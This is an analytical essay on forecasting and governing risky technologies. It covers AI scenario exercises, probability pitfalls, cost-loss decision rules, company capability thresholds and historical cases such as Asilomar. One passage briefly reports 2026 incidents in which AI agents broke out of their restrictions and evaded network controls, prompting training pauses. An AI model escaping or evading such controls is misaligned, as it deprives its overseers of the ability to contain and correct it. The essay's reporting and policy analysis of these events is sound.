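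Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the development of advanced AI, grew out of work at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Teams play governments and AI companies. Each round, they choose what research to fund, what to announce and what to do in secret, and facilitators decide the results, partly by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played over four years. The facilitators saw races between teams make the imagined world less stable. Players often reached international agreements, but these were fragile. Weak cybersecurity mattered a great deal because a team could lose its lead if another stole its work. Unexpected crises also changed the course of games.

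These observations are useful for finding problems, but they are weak evidence about how real governments would behave because they come from the facilitators' experience rather than a controlled comparison. The rules also make it possible to develop extremely powerful AI within a game, which gives players a reason to race. Players also have less at stake than a real president, who might lose an election or start a war.

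Organisers can turn an exercise into an experiment by giving some teams help that others do not get. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND study in which researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. That result dates from 2024 and is weak evidence about today's far more capable models, but others could repeat the test using RAND's design. Organisations also have to act on what they learn, which they failed to do after several pandemic exercises.

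### Do scenarios improve judgement?

A good story can make an event seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average answers, published in 1983, were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

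This is impossible, because every world in which both events happen is also one in which relations are suspended. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake the conjunction fallacy. An invasion gives a reason for the break, so the longer story is easier to believe. Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. People make the mistake less often when they can compare the two versions, but readers of a scenario usually see only the detailed one. They also tend to forget how quickly uncertainty accumulates. If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

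Writing several scenarios does not stop people from overestimating their likelihood. Philip Tetlock, in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), asked specialists to work through different futures for Canada and Japan. They found each future more plausible as they imagined it in more detail, and their probabilities for the alternatives added up to more than 100%. Open-minded experts were more susceptible to this, although they generally made better forecasts than the others.

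Other experiments have produced more favourable results for scenarios. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that management students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with several scenarios. This is usually an improvement, because people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. But people can widen a range without learning anything, so researchers should also check how often the true value falls inside it. In a 2015 study of transport planners, Phadnis and colleagues found that after planners considered a single scenario, their opinions of an investment shifted according to how well it suited that scenario. After considering several scenarios, more planners preferred flexible investments.

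Together, the experiments support using several scenarios to make plans more flexible. They also suggest that people who have just written a vivid scenario should leave estimating its probability to others.

### Three approaches to the future of AI

Recent scenarios for AI range from broad sketches to a month-by-month story. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, describes four scenarios in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The Government Office for Science built its scenarios by combining six uncertainties, including how well people can control AI and how far countries cooperate. *AI 2027*, published by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors in April 2025, follows an imaginary company called OpenBrain as it automates its own research. The story draws on trends, war games and expert advice.

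| | Government Office for Science | Hobbs and colleagues | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures described | Five | Four, with eight variants | One, with two endings |
| Main differences between them | Capability, access, security, adoption, jobs, cooperation | Speed of progress | Whether developers slow down |
| Probabilities | None | None | None for the whole story |
| Main use | Testing government policies | Showing how far AI might develop | Making one possible path concrete enough to check |

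The British scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and ask what it would change. This makes them useful for testing policies but unsuitable as forecasts, because a real government would respond to mass unemployment. The office declines to estimate how likely each scenario is. Yet it forecasts in its key findings that AI capabilities "will continue to increase" and that a few companies will probably still dominate the market in 2030. These forecasts would be easier to check if the office had added numbers.

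In Slow Burn, the slowest of the British scenarios, AI still writes nearly all code by 2030. Hobbs and colleagues include a slower scenario, in which AI stays at roughly its 2025 level. Using information up to October 2025, they concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of their four scenarios. AI has not stalled at that level, since METR's estimates of time horizons kept rising in early 2026. Progress could still stop at a higher level, so a planner should keep the scenario but update its starting point.

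Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, accepts that so much detail makes the story less likely to come true. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he says the team wanted the most plausible story it could write at that level of detail. The scenario's overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing.

Kokotajlo had tried the approach before, in a 2021 post called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the post's accuracy but also lists misses. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He predicted that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but this also happened in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda, which did not appear. The blog's author helped write *AI 2027*, so the praise is not independent.

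In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in its AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses the results as a pace, where 1 means that events are on schedule and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast as in the scenario. The overall pace for the measurable predictions was about 0.65.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
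| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, OpenBrain would go from automated programming to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of during 2027. The authors also expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which moves this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

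The grading is a good example of how to check a scenario against events, but the figure of 0.65 is less firm than it looks. The team averaged its predictions by category because seven of the 15 concerned computing power. A simple average of all 15 would have given 0.75, and the median was 0.84. The growth of METR's time horizons scored 1.04 against one central path from the team's model, but 0.66 against a graph that the team had published with an error. The team also graded its own written predictions and found most of them on schedule, but it admits that some were easy because they described things that were already true.

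A single pace also assumes that events are unfolding in the way predicted, only faster or slower. Stronger revenue and weaker test scores than predicted could mean that they are unfolding differently. The predictions for 2026 are a harder test, and include a leading company with $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion, and AI that makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast.

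The AI Futures Project pushed its forecasts later over the course of 2025, then moved them earlier in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. Anyone who planned only for the dates in the original story would have missed these changes.

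### Putting odds on stories

Carpenter and colleagues propose using imaginative scenarios without letting their writers judge the odds. One group writes a detailed account of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimates how often such an event might happen and how much it would cost. An agency then adds the results to its overall estimate of risk, publishes them and commissions another scenario.

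The proposal is modelled on an American programme that insures against terrorism. In one exercise, the programme asked insurers to imagine a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner, time of day and wind direction. No such attack has happened, but insurers could look up which of their customers were in the affected area and add up the losses. The precedent supports only half of the proposal, because the programme mainly asked about losses and not about the likelihood of the attack, which is harder to estimate.

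The central calculation is:

expected yearly loss = events per year × average loss per event

Suppose underwriters estimate that a disaster involving the laboratory technique has a 0.5% chance of happening each year and would cause a loss of £2 billion. The expected loss is 0.005 × £2 billion = £10 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who never commissions such stories and notices only some of the dangers. If she notices a fifth of them, she will count £2 million a year on average and miss £8 million.

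This advantage depends on the underwriters' errors cancelling out. If the story frightens them into saying 5% instead of 0.5%, they will estimate £100 million, and their error of £90 million will be far larger than hers. Carpenter and colleagues recognise this danger, but argue that independent underwriters can coolly give a dramatic story odds close to zero. But underwriters learn to price risks from past claims, and unprecedented disasters have none. Nobody has yet tested whether a good story sways them less than it swayed Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters.

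The detail in a story also makes its odds harder to estimate. The chance of a bomb at a particular corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday is practically zero, so underwriters have to estimate the chance of the whole class of events that the story represents, such as any radioactive bomb in an American city. If two stories belong to the same class, adding their expected losses counts some of the danger twice. The organisers would need to define the classes before anyone estimates the odds.

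The detail does help people find precautions. Carpenter and colleagues want each story to include at least one step where a different decision would have prevented the disaster. In a story about the laboratory technique, that step might be a supplier accepting a suspicious order. The underwriters could then price the risk with and without screening of orders, and the ministry could compare the difference with the cost of the screening rule.

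Even scenarios with well-judged probabilities might draw attention away from duller risks. In a 1978 study, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found that Americans overestimated deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and murder, and underestimated deaths from less dramatic ones such as diabetes. *What we got wrong*, from the European Union Institute for Security Studies, blames fear for several failed predictions, including the worst expectations about swine flu. Scepticism can also lead to wrong predictions. The same article stated that computers would always need human translators, but Hobbs and colleagues report that AI has matched people on a test of translation between widely spoken languages.

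The best evidence on AI does not support the simple objection that dramatic scenarios distract people from present harms. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that reading about existential risks from AI made people worry more about catastrophe, but no less about present harms such as bias and misinformation. However, survey respondents can worry about both, while a ministry with money for one exercise has to choose. It can at least write a scenario about a slow, ordinary harm for every dramatic one, and ask the same underwriters to price both.

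## Turning a warning into a decision

An official who receives a warning with a probability still has to decide whether to act. Meteorologists have studied this decision since the 1920s, and their simplest method uses only two numbers besides the probability.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose protection against an event costs *C*, and the event costs *L* if it catches people unprotected.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
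|---|---|---|
| Protect | *C* | *C* |
| Do not protect | *L* | 0 |

Someone who protects pays *C* whatever happens. Someone who does not protect pays *L* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, which averages *pL*. Protection is therefore cheaper on average when *pL* is greater than *C*, or:

*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) applies the rule to a governor who may have to evacuate a coastal city before a hurricane. If the evacuation costs a tenth as much as the loss it would prevent, the governor should order it once the chance of the hurricane exceeds 10%. The loss, *L*, includes human suffering, so someone has to put a number on that suffering too.

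Suppose a screening rule for the genome-building technique would cost £1 million and prevent a disaster costing £100 million, so that *C*/*L* is 1%. One group of advisers puts the chance of the disaster at 3% and another at 0.4%, roughly the figures that AI specialists and superforecasters gave for extinction caused by AI. The expected loss without the rule is £3 million at 3%, so the first group would adopt it. At 0.4%, the expected loss is £400,000, so the second group would not. Both groups have reasoned correctly from their own estimates. Their disagreement affects the decision only if the rule costs between £400,000 and £3 million.

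Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* puts the cost of protection at about 3% of the possible loss for raisin growers, 2% to 5% for orchard owners, 1% to 12% for airlines deciding how much fuel to load, and 12.5% for authorities gritting winter roads. The probability at which protection becomes worthwhile therefore differs between users, and a plain "yes" or "no" forecast cannot suit them all. Richardson tested a single forecast of rain five days ahead. Users with a cost-to-loss ratio of about 0.3 gained up to 40% of what a perfect forecast would have been worth to them, but those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing. Probabilities from an ensemble were worth more to every user, because each could choose a threshold for acting. Similarly, a scientist who tells a ministry only that a technique is "dangerous" has chosen the ministry's threshold, probably without knowing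 what protection costs.

The rule also gives a practical meaning to Peirce's score for Finley's tornado forecasts. According to Richardson, the score equals the largest share of a perfect forecast's value that any user could obtain, which goes to a user whose *C*/*L* equals the base rate. If protection against a tornado cost 1.8% of the possible loss, Finley's forecasts would therefore have given a user 52% of the benefit of perfect ones. A user whose protection cost more than 28% of the loss should have ignored his warnings, because a tornado followed only 28% of them. The same reasoning supports Galton's willingness to keep the gale warnings while ending the daily forecasts.

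All this assumes that the probabilities are well calibrated, which nobody can check for an unprecedented disaster. A ministry can still work out the threshold first and then judge from the evidence whether the probability is clearly above or below it, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

### Partial protection and ignored warnings

Few precautions prevent a disaster completely. If a rule removes a share *e* of the expected loss, it saves *e* × *pL* on average, so the ministry should act when:

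*p* > *C* ÷ (*e* × *L*)

If screening prevents half of the expected loss, the threshold in the example rises from 1% to 2%, and the group that estimates the risk at 3% still acts. If screening prevents only a quarter, the threshold is 4% and that group no longer acts. Advisers can spend months arguing about whether the risk is 3% or 4% when nobody knows whether screening would stop a tenth of misuse, which would put the threshold at 10%, or nine-tenths, which would put it at 1.1%.

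People may also ignore the warning. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add a compliance rate to the model, the share of warnings that people heed. In their simplest version, forecasts of every probability are equally common. Suppose protection costs a tenth of the loss, *L*. If everybody complies, officials do best by warning whenever the probability exceeds 10%, which saves an average of 0.405*L* on each occasion. Warning only above 30% saves 0.385*L*. But suppose frequent false alarms cut compliance to 50% at the 10% threshold, while 80% of people comply at the 30% threshold. The savings are then about 0.20*L* and 0.31*L*, so officials do better by warning less often.

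This is a reason to raise the threshold only if false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings. If half the laboratories would ignore any warning, a higher threshold does not help, and the ministry should find out why they ignore warnings.

### Waiting for better information

An official can often wait for a better forecast. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, use the example of an outdoor event on Saturday. Cancelling on Thursday is cheap and cancelling on Friday costs more, but Friday's forecast will be better. The organiser has to consider on Thursday what Friday's forecast might be:

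expected cost of waiting = (chance of cancelling on Friday × Friday's fee) + (chance of going ahead × chance of bad weather in that case × *L*)

If this is more than Thursday's fee, the organiser should cancel at once.

The ministry's problem has the same form. Suppose the screening rule costs £1 million now but £3 million next year, because more laboratories will have bought equipment that needs refitting. The disaster would cost £100 million, and its estimated chance is 3%. A study due next year has a 20% chance of raising the estimate to 12% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 0.75%. The ministry would then act only if the estimate went up, so waiting costs:

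(0.20 × £3 million) + (0.80 × 0.0075 × £100 million) = £1.2 million

Acting now costs £1 million, which is less than the cost of waiting, so the ministry should not wait. If acting next year cost only £1.5 million, waiting would cost £0.9 million and would be better. The calculation assumes that the disaster cannot happen before the study is finished.

Collingridge's dilemma can therefore be a reason either to act now or to wait, depending on how fast control becomes more expensive and how much people will learn. "We need more research" is a good reason for delay only if the research could change the decision. A study that might move the estimate from 3% to 2.5% or 3.5% would be worthless in the first example, since the ministry should act now at any of those figures.

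Jewson and colleagues tested their method on artificial temperature forecasts, where it led to better decisions than three simpler rules. Weather centres can learn from old forecasts how much the next one is likely to change. Forecasters of AI have a much shorter record of revisions, and their predicted dates have moved both earlier and later within a year.

### When the possible loss is enormous

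As *L* grows, the threshold *C*/*L* shrinks towards zero. The economist Charles Jones calculates what this could mean for AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, removing it could justify spending 5% of national output every year, depending on how effective the spending is. In most of the cases he modelled, spending at least 1% a year was worthwhile even if future generations were given no weight. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

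The same arithmetic leads to strange conclusions. At $10 million each, eight billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion, so removing a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would be worth $80 million. Anybody could justify spending that much on a frightening scenario, because no evidence can show that its probability is below one in a billion. Sarma and colleagues make a similar objection to the argument that underpreparing for advanced AI does more harm than overpreparing. They write that this argument, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of precaution. They add that people easily overlook the harms of excessive caution, such as research that nobody starts and rules that only large firms can afford to follow.

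A large *L* is still a good reason to take a small probability seriously, but it does not show that any particular precaution works. If £10 million spent on screening would cut the chance of a disaster from 3% to 2%, and the same money spent on hospital laboratories would cut it to 2.8%, the ministry should pay for screening first. It doesn't need to know *L* to decide this, because *L* is the same in both cases. A precaution can also increase the danger, for instance by driving customers to foreign suppliers that do no screening. A huge *L* magnifies the harm from such a mistake just as it magnifies the benefit of a precaution that works.

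The basic rule is based only on average losses, but a government may care more about avoiding ruin. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, compares the two aims over a month in which a damaging event has a 1 in 30 chance each day and protection costs a tenth of the loss. His imaginary forecaster can catch more events only by raising more false alarms. The average loss is lowest when the forecaster raises false alarms on 8% of the quiet days and catches about 47% of the events. Limiting the largest likely losses raises those figures to 23% and about 75%. Accepting more false alarms can therefore be reasonable for somebody who could not survive a bad month. Stephenson's result depends on repeated, independent events, so it supports caution about a single unprecedented disaster only by analogy.

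### Triggers fixed in advance

Good decisions are harder to make when a product is nearly ready and many people will lose money if it is late, so planners try to settle beforehand what evidence would make them reconsider.

Assumption-based planning, a method from RAND, does this by looking for weak points in a plan. According to RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), unwelcome surprises often come from the failure of an assumption that an organisation's leaders had forgotten they were making. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, sets out five steps, which the ministry could follow like this:

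| Step | The ministry's plan for the laboratory technique |
|---|---|
| List the assumptions | Only specialist laboratories can use the technique, and inspectors can visit them all |
| Find those that are both essential to the plan and vulnerable | Inspection fails if there are thousands of users, and cheap kits could bring that about |
| Choose signposts that would show an assumption failing | A company offers a kit for less than £10,000 |
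| Take shaping actions to keep the assumption true | Require a licence to buy the kits |
| Take hedging actions in case it fails anyway | Train hospitals to recognise an engineered infection |

A signpost becomes a trigger once somebody has promised to act when it appears. The ministry would have to name an official to watch the price of kits, and set a deadline for that official to report.

Sarma and colleagues propose that governments revise plans that assume slow AI progress if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks by themselves, or if AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. They recommend basing security measures on what a model can do in tests, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen poses a risk as soon as it exists. They say help for displaced workers can depend on what happens to jobs and wages, provided that governments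 have already built the systems needed to deliver it.

Yet Sarma and colleagues warn against letting such indicators trigger an automatic response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached the ceiling of tests designed to last for years, and no single achievement changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, and people dispute what it means when a system reaches one. This is a good argument against automatic bans but a weaker one against automatic reviews, which commit a government only to looking at the evidence by a certain date and publishing its reasons if it decides to do nothing.

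The two triggers show how hard it is to word a trigger. In spring 2026, METR's tests could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, or two working days, so a model might have managed a project of several weeks without METR being able to tell. The proposal also does not specify whether the model must succeed half the time or nearly always.

"Half of AI research" is just as ambiguous. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it adopted in May. In September it reported, based on ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. So the trigger had been met if "research" meant writing code, but not if it meant leading the work. If the share Claude leads kept rising by about four percentage points a month, it would pass 50% in early 2027, which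 would give a government little time to start preparing once the trigger was met.

### Company thresholds in 2026

Several AI companies have written their own triggers, called capability thresholds. Each company names a dangerous ability, tests its models for it and promises stronger safeguards if a model has it. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels. A model that reaches "High" must have safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. For cybersecurity, "Critical" means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

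In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed the Critical level on 1 September and began a limited release two days later. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

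The threshold therefore affected what OpenAI did. The company declared an inconvenient result, and in August it acted on a suspicion instead of waiting for proof. It had had at least three weeks to prepare, so the two days between the declaration and the release were less hasty than they may seem. The weakness is that OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged whether Astra had crossed it, decided which safeguards were good enough and stood to earn money from the release. Even if all its judgements were honest, outsiders had little means of checking them.

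Most of the other pauses that summer came after AI agents broke out of their restrictions, not after a model crossed a published threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares models for release, and a hold on its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In late September, after an agent evaded network controls, OpenAI announced a much broader pause for its most capable models and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

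These pauses are evidence that companies will sometimes accept delay and expense for safety. They are less encouraging about triggers, because most of the pauses came only after actual failures. Also, nobody else can check a condition like "when we are confident."

Anthropic had meanwhile weakened a trigger in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead, which would not make anybody safer. It promised to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

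The cost-loss rule shows why a company may decide in good faith against a pause that society should want. Suppose a pause would cost the company £1 billion and prevent a possible disaster costing £100 billion, of which £10 billion would fall on the company. Society should want the pause if the chance of disaster is above 1%, but the company, counting only its own losses, should want it only if the chance is above 10%. At 3%, the company would therefore carry on when society would prefer it to stop. Competition widens this gap because it raises the cost of stopping without changing the harm to everyone else.

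The rule also explains why Anthropic could drop its promise to stop alone and later call for a joint slowdown, as its chief executive did in September. If rivals stop too, pausing puts each company at less of a disadvantage. But a promise that lapses whenever competition is close will lapse when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic still paused some work in August without the old pledge, but outsiders now have less to hold the company to.

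### An alert from outside the company

Under Article 90 of the European Union's AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The panel may do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at European level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The panel must state the facts and its reasons.

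The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, require the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the market. Members of the panel must be independent of AI developers, so they do not lose money when they raise an alert. However, the Commission does not have to act on an alert, and the panel may struggle to learn about a danger that only the company has seen. The Act also mainly targets models on the European market, but several of the incidents in 2026 happened during training or testing. An alert would be more useful if the Commission had to answer it publicly by a fixed date.

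### Why sound warnings go unused

Governments have often failed to use good advice. One reason is that a precaution costs money now, but if it prevents a disaster, nobody gets credit. Three cases show other obstacles.

The United States Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 so that it would not have to rely on the president's departments for technical advice. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the two parties, oversaw the office, which produced about 750 reports. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defence, on plans to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. Carter concluded that the prospect of a near-perfect defence was too remote to guide policy. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper. The office had outside experts review it, and they supported Carter. The programme continued, but no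 country has built such a defence.

Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut spending, and the Office of Technology Assessment closed in September 1995, although it cost only about $22 million a year. Critics complained that its reports took too long, often more than a year, and some Republicans still resented its work on missile defence. The office had also offered options instead of recommending particular policies, which protected its reputation for fairness but left few politicians with a strong reason to defend it. Nobody can show how much worse later decisions were without it.

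Britain's Day Review of 2013 dealt with a different problem. Departments were already producing plenty of foresight, but Jon Day, who chaired the government's Joint Intelligence Committee, found that they often duplicated each other's work and that much of it did not reach decision-makers. Among other remedies, he proposed a group of senior officials to oversee the work. A parliamentary committee complained in 2014 that the new arrangements were too closed to outsiders and made too little use of the Government Office for Science, which already had a foresight team. The review made it easier for warnings to reach the top of government, but it gave no minister a duty to respond, so a report could still be discussed without anyone acting on it.

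Exercise Cygnus, a pandemic exercise held in October 2016, reached the right people but changed too little. Over three days, more than 900 participants from government, the health service and local agencies rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and resources could not cope with such a pandemic, and made 22 recommendations. Many remained unfinished when Covid-19 arrived. Officials kept the report from the public until October 2020, so few outsiders could ask about progress.

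The official Covid inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from pandemic planning. It also criticised the plans themselves, because the government had prepared for influenza and for coping with its effects, and had thought much less about preventing a new disease from spreading. Exercise Cygnus had the same focus, so it did not rehearse mass testing or a lockdown. Carrying out all 22 of the exercise's recommendations would have helped, particularly in social care, but would still have left large gaps.

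The inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a published report within three months and an action plan within six. These deadlines are modest triggers that make a minister's inaction obvious but cannot force the minister to spend money.

### Anticipatory governance

The cost-loss rule assumes that somebody has already decided whose losses count. It also treats the technology as fixed, so people can only choose whether to protect themselves against it. David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, developed a broader approach called anticipatory governance, first for nanotechnology. He defines it as a capacity, spread widely through society, to manage new technologies while that is still possible. It combines three activities.

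One approach combines foresight, public engagement and integration. In public engagement, people who are not specialists discuss what they want from a technology before companies have built it into products. In 2008, for example, researchers brought together groups of citizens at six places across the United States to discuss technologies for enhancing human abilities. Integration brings social scientists and ethicists into the laboratory. In one programme, they spent about 12 weeks alongside researchers, regularly asking them why they had chosen one material or method over another and what the alternatives were.

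Such a visitor might ask the inventors of the genome-building technique whether the machine could be made to reject dangerous sequences. That check would be easier to add to a prototype than to machines already in use. Residents near the laboratories might accept a small risk of an accident for a vaccine but not for a cosmetic product, a preference the ministry could not have learned from the probability of an accident.

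The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected in 2007 that ethicists who debate speculative technologies can come to treat remote possibilities as imminent and neglect present problems. Guston answers that the aim is to practise responding to many futures, not to predict one. This is reasonable, but it makes success hard to measure, because no particular event would show that the practice had failed. The laboratory visits also have a practical limit, since they depend on researchers who are willing to be questioned and free to change course, and a university laboratory with a public grant has more of that freedom than a company racing its rivals.

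## Warnings about earlier technologies and what became of them

Scientists warned about recombinant DNA in the 1970s, nanotechnology around 2000 and mirror life in 2024 before anyone could show that these technologies had done harm. Nanotechnology has two columns in the table because it prompted two very different warnings, one about self-copying machines and one about tiny particles.

| | Recombinant DNA | Self-copying machines | Nanoparticles | Mirror bacteria |
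|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who warned? | Biologists in the field | An engineer who promoted the technology | Toxicologists, then two British academies | Biologists, some of whom had hoped to build them |
| On what evidence? | Reasoning from a tumour virus | Calculation and analogy with bacteria | Diseases caused by asbestos and fine dust | Biochemistry and tests on mirror molecules |
| How early? | As the first experiments became possible | Decades early, if the machines are possible at all | After some products had gone on sale | At least a decade early |
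| What did people do? | Paused, then wrote graded rules | Very little | Some research and slow changes to chemical rules | Called for a ban and began to argue about its limits |
| Was the warning right? | Mostly not, about accidents | Nothing so far suggests it | Yes, for some fibres | Nobody knows |

### Recombinant DNA

*The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) describes a warning about recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have spliced together from different organisms. In June 1971, Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory telephoned Paul Berg at Stanford University about Berg's plan to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and Pollack was afraid that it might cause cancer in people. Berg dismissed the objection at first,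 then talked to colleagues and abandoned the experiment a few months later.

In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists to stop two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes these as giving bacteria a type of drug resistance they did not already have, and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. In February 1975, more than 140 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, to decide whether to continue the pause. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* calls the pause the first voluntary moratorium by scientists in any discipline on experiments in a new field.

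In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the participants admitted that their estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They had no accidents from which to estimate a base rate. They sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each to a level of containment. For minimal-risk experiments, they called for laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench. For high-risk experiments, they called for air locks, showers, filtered exhaust and specially weakened bacteria that could hardly grow outside the laboratory. They put off some experiments, including any with toxin genes.

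They also planned to make the standards strictest at the beginning and revise them later, because further research might show that many hazards were less serious or less likely than they seemed. This was close to Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to reverse.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned these principles into detailed rules in 1976 and soon began to relax them. In 1979 government scientists reported that they had put DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria, and that the mice were rarely or never infected. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the requirements for many experiments with a weakened laboratory strain that about 80% of studies used, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

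*Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) concludes that the fears of monstrous microbes were greatly overstated. Containment may have prevented some accidents, but decades of work under looser rules support this conclusion. The pause was still defensible, because it delayed some experiments by months at a time when nobody could rule out an epidemic, and companies were selling human insulin from engineered bacteria by 1982.

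A more serious criticism is that the meeting avoided the subject of deliberate misuse, which was already a real danger, and spent its time on a danger that later faded. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the meeting that the technique might be the most potent technology yet for biological warfare, then ruled the subject out of discussion. A working group on plasmids wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against military use. The organisers left this out, and Berg offered a vaguer sentence about experiments too dangerous for any existing containment. Yet Cobb points out that the Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to develop weapons with recombinant DNA. A stronger statement would probably not have stopped that programme, since the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month after the meeting, did not stop it. But it might have led more biologists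 to watch for military uses of their work.

The meeting also had few outsiders. Berg seems to have chosen most of the participants himself. Science for the People, a group of radical scientists, sent a document that, according to one organiser, most people read and threw away. None of its members attended, and one of them, Jonathan King, said that a single left-winger among 150 people would have been "a set-up". Before Asilomar, the public argument in the United States was about whether anyone should engineer human beings. Afterwards, according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, it turned to laboratory leaks, regulation and who should make the decisions.

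In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and asked a board of local residents to study them. After hearing months of evidence, the board recommended letting the work continue under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. This is only one city's experience, but it is evidence against the fear that non-scientists would simply ban what they did not understand. The NIH also broadened its advisory committee in December 1978, adding 14 members, six of whom were not biologists.

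### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the engineering of structures smaller than about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. The American engineer Eric Drexler promoted it in *Engines of Creation* (1986), and also described how it might go wrong. He imagined a microscopic machine that could build a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there would have been 36 doublings:

2³⁶ = about 69 billion machines

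In less than two days, he calculated, they would outweigh the Earth. People called this nightmare "grey goo".

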